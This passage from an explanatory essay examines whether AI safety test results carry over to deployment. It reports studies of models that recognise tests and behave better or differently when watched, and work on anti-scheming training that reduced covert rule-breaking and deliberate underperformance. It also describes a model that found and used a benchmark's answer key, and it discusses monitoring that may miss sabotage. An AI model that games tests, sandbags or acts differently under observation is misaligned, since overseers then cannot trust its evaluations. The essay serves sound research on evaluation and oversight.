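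This is a good result for a difficult case, but it depends on having the full state of the code, which was available for only part of the traffic. The original session also becomes less useful when the new model's actions differ greatly from those recorded in it. A stronger model may recognise a simulation that GPT-5.4 mistakes for real use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot use a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. For each of the three models, Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

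The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. WildChat was less useful for ranking models, because it correctly predicted which of two would do better only 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone could use it to estimate roughly how common a problem is, but they would often pick the wrong model in a close comparison.

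*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used had only one or two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work.

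They also compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 prompts and a judge model to detect any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, a tool that invents scenarios for audits. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The tests are very different, but their rankings may agree because both mainly measure general quality, such as how often a model invents facts. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that WildChat can rank models on rare, serious failures.

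### How often models recognise tests

All of this assumes that the model would give the same reply in the simulation as in the product. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could make that assumption false. If the model answers the same request differently because its surroundings resemble a test, the setting itself affects the outcome. The selection node then points to the model's internal state, and reweighting the prompts does not remove the difference.

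Williams and colleagues used three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model classified complete transcripts as tests or real use. For the other two, copies of the model checked its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone would oversee or score its work.

| Share of transcripts | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
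|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The simulation looked much more like real use than the conventional tests did. The classifier seems to have relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, so some of the gap should be easy to close. Anthropic lowered awareness in Petri audits by rewriting implausible scenarios and adding a realism classifier. But ordinary conversations also differ from scheming tests in that they rarely give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage, so a simulation built from them provides little evidence of how the model would behave if it had one.

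A model's written output also doesn't fully show what it has recognised. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares stated awareness in tests and in deployment traffic, but warns that a model that says nothing may still be aware. Internal measurements in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) support this warning. A simple classifier reading the activations of six open models could tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in every model. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70 percent of the time.

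Models appear to be recognising tests more often. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice. Such signs appeared in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5 (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

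### What recognition does to behaviour

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that found this pattern in a single environment, where the task tempts a model to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The size of the improvement between versions therefore depended heavily on that sentence. Fable 5.2 cheated about three-fifths as often as Fable 5.1 without it, and about an eighth as often with it. Peralice calls the result tentative.

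Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite effect in long agent tasks where the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong objective lowered it. Some of these models may therefore have looked unsafe because they misunderstood the test's objective.

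*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar dependence on objectives in Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when, in its reasoning, it treated the prompt as a test of ability rather than a test of safety. An intervention that suppresses all mention of testing does not distinguish between these two cases.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models and found that detecting tests, changing behaviour and responding to attempts at control were only weakly related. Only one of 15 correlations was significant. They still describe safety scores from tests as an upper limit on how safely a model behaves in deployment, but Hsu and Arnesen's results show that this does not always hold. A developer who knows only that a model recognises tests therefore cannot tell whether to adjust its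 score up or down.

### What a test score can still support

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the behavioural change directly. Their evaluation differential is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like ones, for the same tasks:

$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

Several published findings suggest that the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment may be large. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its questions came from a web research benchmark and changed its behaviour, finding the answer key and using it. In another, Anthropic translated a model's internal activations into text and found signs of test recognition in 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 percent of runs in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. This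 second finding shows that the model represented the two contexts differently, but not that it behaved differently, because nobody measured its behaviour on matched tasks in both.

An average score cannot show the differential. Suppose half of the contexts are test-like and half are deployment-like. One model shows a behaviour in every test-like context and no deployment-like ones, while another shows it half of the time in both. Both models average 50 percent, but the first has a differential of 100 points and the second has a differential of zero. Running more items of the same kinds would not distinguish the models unless evaluators reported the results for each half separately.

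Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit a claim according to its form and what is known about the differential.

| Claim | What survives |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | The claim stands for the tested conditions |
| The model does this at a given rate in deployment | A rough range, or a limit on one side if the direction of the differential is known |
| The deployed rate is below a safety threshold | Nothing about deployment, if the differential is large enough to put the rate over the threshold |
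| Any claim whose differential nobody can estimate | A weakened claim, with a statement of what evidence is missing |

In their example of a threshold claim, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10 percent of runs in deployment. If the differential is −20 points, the deployed rate is 5 + 20 = 25 percent, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

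The same arithmetic applies to a comparison between methods. If $\tau$ is the method contrast in tests and each method has its own differential, the contrast in deployment is

$$\tau^* = \tau - (\mathrm{ED}_1 - \mathrm{ED}_0)$$

If two methods' failure rates rise by the same amount between testing and deployment, the difference between them stays the same. But suppose one method fails in 5 percent of tests and another in 8 percent. If the first method's failure rate rises by 20 percentage points in deployment and the second's by only 10, their deployed rates are 25 and 18 percent, and the ranking reverses. Such a reversal is most likely when one of the methods makes the model better at recognising tests.

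Vishwarupe and colleagues propose estimating the differential by writing out the claim, building a deployment-like version of each task, checking whether people and models can tell the versions apart, and running both. They would then remove suspicious cues one at a time to see which matter. They have applied this only to published reports, so they have no measured differential for any model. They also warn that a developer who alone decides what counts as deployment-like could turn the audit into a formality. Simulated conversations like OpenAI's could serve as the deployment-like version, at least for chat.

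### Anti-scheming training

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025) shows how a model's awareness of being tested can confound the measured benefit of a safety method. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's. As a proxy for it, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason over written rules against such behaviour before acting, then ran 26 tests that differed substantially from the training tasks.

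| Covert actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The trained models also reasoned more often about being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this work, reports that this happened even though the researchers had removed examples of such reasoning from the training data. So the training may have reduced covert actions by changing the models' general behaviour, by making them recognise tests more often, or both.

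To test the second explanation, the researchers edited the written reasoning. Removing statements that the situation was a test made covert actions more common, and adding such statements made them less common. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this shows that awareness of being tested lowered the measured rate, so it may account for part of the reduction.

We can work out how much recognition would be needed to explain the whole reduction. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be its rates of covert action when it does and doesn't:

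$$P(\text{covert}) = a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$$

Suppose that training changed only $a$, and that the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, so $f_1 = 0$. Since o3's rate of covert action was 13 percent before training, $f_0$ must be at least 13 percent. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4 percent, o3 would have to recognise at least 97 percent of the tests. GPT-5.2 stated its awareness in only 27 percent of its runs on scheming tests from the same study. But when asked, it classified 99.99 percent of those runs as tests, so o3 could conceivably have recognised that many without saying so, and the calculation doesn't rule out awareness as the whole explanation.

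Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore keep the claim that the training reduced covert actions under the tested conditions, and suspend the claim about deployment. Removing the model's statements that it is being tested does not reproduce deployment, because the model may still recognise a test without saying so, and deployment differs from the test in many other ways. The most informative comparison would suppress these statements in both the trained and untrained models, to hold awareness as constant as possible. If training still produced a large reduction in covert actions, more of the benefit would probably carry over to deployment.

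### Can a safe test ever be realistic enough?

Some safety researchers argue that no amount of engineering can make a test fully realistic. A test of a model that isn't yet trusted has to limit the damage the model could do, whereas a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. The two therefore always differ in at least one respect, and a sufficiently capable model could recognise the difference. The same problem affects attempts to measure whether a model knows it is being tested. To check such a measure, researchers need to know how the model behaves in a real deployment, which is what they are trying to predict.

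The argument is much stronger for agents than for plain chat, because testing an agent means replacing real tools with restricted or simulated ones. In plain chat, a tester can give the model an old conversation, read the reply and delete it, without removing anything from the model's input to make the test safe.

One reply is that a difference matters only if the model can detect it. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether models can work out facts about their situation and get around oversight, and argues that a model which fails is very unlikely to scheme successfully in deployment. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and it holds only if the model was trying to pass. The detection rates near 100 percent for conventional alignment tests suggest that this kind of argument already fails for those tests.

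Another reply is that researchers can estimate an upper limit on how well an untrusted model could recognise a test, without deploying it. Human experts, helped by trusted AI systems, would explore two sets of environments, one resembling the safety tests and the other giving them the real powers of a deployment. They and a classifier trained on records of their attempts would then try to tell the two sets apart. If neither did better than chance, a model of similar ability would probably not do much better.

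This would give stronger evidence than asking the model whether it recognises a test, since the result would not depend on the model's honesty or effort. It is also expensive, and the limit holds only if the experts and classifier are at least as good at the task as the model. Language models can infer a lot from small details of text, so human experts may miss cues that a model would use. Even a successful trial covers only the environments it includes, and a widely used model will meet others. The proposal's supporters expect it to work for models up to about the level of human experts, but not for much more capable ones.

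A model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test would not need such a limit. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude, but comparing two kinds of test cannot fully establish it, since both are tests. Direct evidence comes only after release, when the developer can run the same graders on real traffic, as in OpenAI's fifth step. If a model could do serious harm on its first day, this evidence may come too late, so the developer would have to start with fewer permissions and add more as the evidence accumulates.

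## Deciding when the deployed effect cannot be calculated

Sometimes a developer cannot calculate a method's deployed effect before release, because nobody can measure a mechanism that differs between the benchmark and the product, or because the benchmark left out conditions that will occur in deployment. The developer may still be able to show which of two methods is better in the product, or put a bound on how far the deployed effect could be from the benchmark result.

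### Testing the sign in several settings

In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman test claims about an effect's sign by deliberately varying a study's populations, treatments, outcomes or contexts and checking whether the sign stays the same. Their partial conjunction test counts how many of the variations show the effect.

In the invented example below, a developer compares a refusal-trained model with the same model without that training in four settings. Each p-value is the probability of measuring a benefit at least this large if the training did not help in that setting.

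| Setting, from smallest p-value to largest | p-value | Multiply by | Product | Adjusted p-value | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.001 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Helps in at least 1 |
| Long conversations | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 | 0.036 | Helps in at least 2 |
| Web search | 0.015 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.036 | Helps in at least 3 |
| Tools that change files | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Helps in all 4 |

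To claim that training helps in at least three settings, the developer has to rule out that it fails to help in two or more. If it fails in two, luck has two chances to produce a small p-value, so the test doubles the third-smallest one. The product is 0.030, but evidence for three settings can't be stronger than evidence for two, so the test carries down the 0.036 from the row above. With $K$ settings and p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the rule is

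$$\tilde p_{(r)} = \max\left\{\tilde p_{(r-1)},\ (K-r+1)\,p_{(r)}\right\}$$

starting from $\tilde p_{(1)} = K p_{(1)}$. At the usual 5 percent level, the developer has evidence that training helps in at least three settings, but not that it helps in all four. Egami and Hartman advise reporting every row, which needs no further correction.

The rule is valid even if all four settings reuse the same prompts. If each setting has its own prompts, the p-values are independent, and the developer can use a less strict formula from the paper's supplement. The adjusted p-value for three settings then falls to 0.020, but the one for all four stays at 0.20. The developer can lower it only by collecting more data on tools that change files. The p-value of 0.20 there could mean that the training doesn't help or that the test was too small to show that it does.

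Counting how many estimates pass can miss a pattern among those that don't. Egami and Hartman reanalysed survey experiments in the United States and Denmark on whether people's party loyalty affects how much credit they give the government for good economic news. For opposition supporters, 11 of 12 estimates passed the test. For government supporters, 8 of 12 passed, and most of the estimates that did not support the theory came from Denmark. For someone planning to apply the finding in a country like Denmark, those Danish results matter more than the eight passes.

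Combining this test with reweighting can make the estimates too imprecise to support any conclusion. The canvassing experiment in Miami measured support for an anti-discrimination law before people saw an attack advertisement, just after, and again later. The canvassing appeared to raise support each time, and all three results passed the test. After Egami and Hartman reweighted the participants to represent the county's registered voters, the three estimates were still positive, but none passed the test at any threshold.

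### Why the test doesn't cover unfamiliar settings

Egami and Hartman assume that a method's effect in the product lies between its smallest and largest effects in the tested settings. Under this range assumption, a method that helps in every tested setting also helps in the product. If it helps in only three of four, it may not help in the product, which could resemble the fourth.

Results from the tested settings cannot confirm the range assumption. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the consistency method ACT reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. A developer who had tested only the first two flaws would have seen a reduction in both and been wrong to expect one in sycophancy. Adaptive attackers make the assumption especially doubtful because they look for conditions outside the tested range.

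Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by choosing some settings where they expect the method to do unusually well and some where they expect it to do unusually badly. Adding settings also helps, but on a fixed budget it leaves fewer prompts for each. Egami and Hartman would accept that loss of precision, because researchers can improve precision in other ways but can't make up for a missing setting.

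### Comparing separate studies

Checking whether published studies of the same method agree, instead of running new tests, can mislead a developer, as Slough and Tyson (2025) show in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*. They describe a study by its setting, how it measures the outcome, and which two treatments it compares (its contrast). Results may differ because the effect changes between settings, or because the studies measured or compared different things.

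For example, on the invented benchmark at the start, a study comparing Method 2 with no method would find that it prevents 15 failures per hundred, while a study comparing it with Method 1 would find that it allows 3 more failures per hundred than Method 1. The two results have opposite signs even though the model, prompts and scoring are identical. If the second study also used a different model, a reader could easily conclude that Method 2 doesn't work on that model.

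Slough and Tyson call studies harmonised if they use the same measure and the same contrast. They prove that harmonised studies have true effects of the same sign if and only if the sign holds across all their settings. If studies are not harmonised, their effects may differ in sign because of their designs, or agree by coincidence. The same problem affects comparisons of effect size. Random error can make even harmonised studies appear to disagree, so the comparison also needs a sound estimate from each study.

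Adding more studies does not solve this. Random errors tend to average out as studies accumulate, but Slough and Tyson show that the influence of mismatched designs grows. Twenty papers on an unlearning method, each with its own scorer and baseline, could therefore be a less reliable guide to transfer than two with matched designs.

This seems to conflict with Egami and Hartman's advice to vary treatments and outcomes on purpose, but they know what they varied and state an assumption that links the variations to the target. A reader who collects published results usually has neither that knowledge nor such an assumption. Slough and Tyson suggest working up from repeating an experiment to testing the wider phenomenon. A developer could first repeat the original comparison in the new setting with the same scorer, then change the scorer, then the baseline.

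### Bounds from two tested systems

If the sign of a method's effect differs between tested systems, the developer can ask how large or small the effect in the product could be. This approach, called partial identification, gives a range for an effect when the data and assumptions do not determine a single value. Boyarsky and colleagues illustrate it with two experimental sites, and their example is easy to adapt to safety methods.

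Suppose that in plain chat, A prevents five more failures per hundred requests than B, an advantage of 5 points. In an agent with both tools and a long context, A prevents three fewer than B, an advantage of −3 points. The product will have tools but only short conversations, and nobody has tested either method in that setting.

Let $\theta_t$ be the change in A's advantage when the model gets tools, and $\theta_l$ the change when the context is long. Assume that the two changes add, so that a long context shifts the advantage by the same amount with or without tools. The agent result then gives

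$$5 + \theta_t + \theta_l = -3, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta_l = -8 - \theta_t$$

The developer wants to know $\tau^* = 5 + \theta_t$, but the data determine only the sum of the two changes. Tools could account for all of the 8-point drop or none of it.

Now suppose that neither factor can shift the advantage by more than $M$ points. The limit on tools means that $\theta_t$ is at least $-M$. The limit on long context means that $-8 - \theta_t$ is also at least $-M$, so $\theta_t$ is at most $M - 8$. Adding 5 to both ends gives

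$$5 - M \;\le\; \tau^* \;\le\; M - 3$$

| Largest shift allowed for either factor | A's advantage in the product | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | exactly 1 | A is better |
| 5 points | 0 to 2 | A is at least as good |
| 6 points | −1 to 3 | open |
| 8 points | −3 to 5 | open |

The limit can't be below 4 points, because if two factors together shift the advantage by 8, at least one of them must shift it by 4 or more. With a limit of 8, the interval runs from one tested result to the other, as it would under the range assumption.

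The ranking now depends on whether tools or long context could shift the advantage by more than 5 points. Earlier work on how much tools changed the difference between similar methods might provide evidence. In their study of small loans, Boyarsky and colleagues limit the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each site characteristic to one standard deviation of the outcome. They recommend adding restrictions one at a time and reporting how each changes the interval. Readers can then see whether the conclusion comes from the data or from a convenient limit.

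The assumption that the factors add may be wrong, as it was for web search and the ChatGPT website in the tests by Encarnación and colleagues. Boyarsky and colleagues allow for such interactions but can require them to be no larger than the separate effects. If the interaction here can be as large as the smaller separate effect, a limit of 5 gives an interval from 0 to 3.5 instead of 0 to 2. The lower end stays at 0 because it depends only on the plain-chat result and the limit on tools, so the claim that A is at least as good does not depend on the factors adding.

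These intervals also treat the measured advantages as exact. If the plain-chat figure has a margin of error of 2 points, the lower end for a limit of 5 could be −2, and the interval would no longer show which method ranks higher. Boyarsky and colleagues show that small errors in adjusting for the two systems' different prompts can make the equations appear to have a single solution, so the analysis returns one number when the data support only a range. They designed their estimator to prevent this.

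### Worst-case bounds from a selection diagram

The calculation above needs a limit on how much each factor matters, which the developer may be unable to justify. Partial transportability, which Jalaldoust and colleagues developed, uses a selection diagram instead. It looks for the highest risk in the target that is compatible with the source data and the diagram. If $\psi$ is the loss from an error, the bound is a number $q_{\max}$ such that

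$$E_{P^*}[\psi] \le q_{\max}$$

for every set of causal models that reproduces the source data and fits the diagram.

In the example with plain and disguised requests, if the selection node points only at the kind of request, the deployed mix could be anything. In the worst case, every request is disguised, and method A fails on 30 percent of them and method B on 12 percent. Choosing B gives the lower worst-case failure rate, but B may still fail more often than A on the actual mix. To rank the methods, the developer has to bound the difference between their failure rates, which here ranges from 5 points in A's favour to 18 points in B's.

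The calculation needs three inputs:

- a fixed model or method to evaluate, with a rule for scoring its errors
- data from one or more source settings that record the variables in the diagram
- for each source, a statement of which mechanisms may differ from the target

It needs no data from the target. A second source can help even if neither source closely resembles the product. In one of the paper's examples, the target shares its outcome mechanism with the first source and its input mechanism with the second, so each source restricts a different part of the target model.

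To find the worst case, a computer has to search through possible mechanisms. For one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no outcome, only four rules can connect them: the outcome is always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite. Any hidden mechanism can be described by the probabilities of these rules, and which rule applies may be correlated with the input. The computer considers only probabilities that match the source data and picks those that give the highest target risk. The number of rules grows quickly, to about 4.3 billion for five yes-or-no inputs, so Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to search larger problems. If such a search misses the true worst case, the reported bound is too low.

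More source data can't remove the uncertainty that the diagram leaves. If the selection node points at the outcome and no other source shares the outcome's mechanism, the worst case may be that the method fails on every request. For a language model with altered weights and unrecorded internal states, the worst-case bound will often be this uninformative.

### Choosing what to do

The developer can use the benchmark result as it stands, use only its sign (whether the method helped or hurt), run another test, release in stages, or refuse the claim. These choices need different evidence.

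| Choice | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Transfer the measured effect | A transport formula with all its terms measured, or good reason to think that no relevant mechanism differs |
| Transfer only the sign | The same sign in all of several deliberately varied settings, with a reason to think the product is within their range, or bounds that exclude zero |
| Run one more test | Bounds that leave the decision open, and a safe test whose result could settle it |
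| Release in stages | Early harm that would be tolerable and reversible, monitoring that detects it, and a rule for stopping |
| Refuse the claim | Bounds that include unacceptable harm, with no safe way to narrow them |

Boyarsky and colleagues point out that making a choice from bounds also requires a way to value the outcomes and an attitude towards uncertainty. Suppose A's advantage over B is between −1 and 3 points. Choosing A could turn out at most 1 point worse than choosing B, and choosing B could turn out at most 3 points worse than choosing A, so a developer who wants to limit the largest possible mistake would choose A. If A also refuses so many harmless requests that the developer counts it as a loss of 2 points, the interval becomes −3 to 1 and the developer would choose B by the same rule.

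The most useful additional test is of the product itself, with tools and short conversations. If that is too dangerous or expensive, the developer could test long conversations without tools. When the factors add, A's advantages in that setting and in the product must sum to 5 − 3 = 2 points, so an advantage of 0 in long conversations without tools would mean an advantage of 2 in the product. Testing thousands of extra prompts in plain chat would make the 5-point figure more precise but leave the interval at −1 to 3.

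However, the indirect test is less precise because it combines three measurements. If each has an independent margin of error of 2 points, the combined estimate has a margin of about 3.5 points, so an estimated advantage of 2 points would not settle the ranking. A direct test with a 2-point margin would just about settle it, and would not depend on the assumption that the factors' effects add. Before running either test, the developer should check that some plausible result would change the decision.

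**Staged release.** Some conditions exist only after release, but the developer can start with a small number of users. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow for capability assessments, and opened it to the public on July 9, 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Such a stage can reveal what a model is able to do, but it provides little evidence about misuse, because trusted partners are unlikely to behave like the attackers a public product attracts. A later stage should therefore include a small random share of ordinary traffic.

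The developer should write the stopping rule before the first stage. If the highest tolerable rate is one serious failure per 1,000 sessions, the developer could expand only after 3,000 sessions with no serious failure, which is enough to exclude a higher rate with 95 percent confidence. A much safer system, with one serious failure per 10,000 sessions, would pass this test about 74 percent of the time. The developer can stop at any point, but should not expand early even if the first few hundred sessions look good.

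This arithmetic assumes the monitoring detects every failure. If it detects half, the developer needs 6,000 sessions without a detected failure for the same confidence. The rule also assumes later users resemble earlier ones, so the developer should start a new count with each expansion to a new group. The rule is useless if the developer can't undo the release, as when a company publishes a model's weights.

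**Refusing the claim.** Refusing a claim means only that the evidence does not support it, and the method may still work. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR, which evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their safety, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. A developer whose claim is refused can gather better evidence or make a narrower claim.

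### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A later METR review shows how a claim can be acceptable for one model and not for the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

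Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the alignment training and safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

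A bound on risk shows how limited capabilities can support the conclusion for the July models. Let $a$ be the probability that a model attempts serious sabotage, and $s$ the probability that an attempt succeeds. The risk is $a \times s$. If $s$ is 0.1 percent, a value invented for this example, the risk is at most 0.1 percent even if the model is certain to try, so the bound does not require knowing whether the model is aligned.

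The same reasoning gives a much weaker limit for a stronger model. If $s$ rises to 20 percent and $a$ is still unknown, the risk could be as high as 20 percent. To bring the limit back to 0.1 percent, the developer would have to show that $a$ is at most 0.5 percent, a claim about alignment that the earlier argument did not require. In a selection diagram, the selection node points at capability, and no earlier test includes a model as capable as the new one. The absence of catastrophes from previous models cannot substitute for such a test, because those models might have been unable to cause one.

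The capability argument does apply to weaker models, which is presumably why Anthropic's February claim covered Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" model. Extending an assessment to future models takes more care. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. If such an assessment depends on limited capabilities, its scope has to include a capability limit, and someone has to check each new model against that limit.

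Anthropic can measure each new model's capabilities and renew the argument whenever they are still low enough, as long as the tests can still distinguish a safe level of capability from a dangerous one. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic also acknowledges in its own report that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and behaviour may change suddenly with scale.

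The time between checks matters too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A safety margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace would now last about six months. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the August report that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

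A reader could therefore accept that risk from the July models was low, noting that this conclusion depends on their limited capabilities. The reader should not accept the same argument for a stronger model until Anthropic either shows that the model is still below a stated capability limit or provides separate evidence about alignment or safeguards.

That separate evidence is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. So nobody can yet give a well-supported value for $a$. Anthropic could instead keep $s$ low by restricting and monitoring a stronger model, then expanding its access in stages. The argument would then depend on the safeguards. After seeing examples that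 Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Before the first stage, Anthropic would need to measure how much sabotage its monitoring misses, using attempts by a model at least as capable as the one it plans to deploy.
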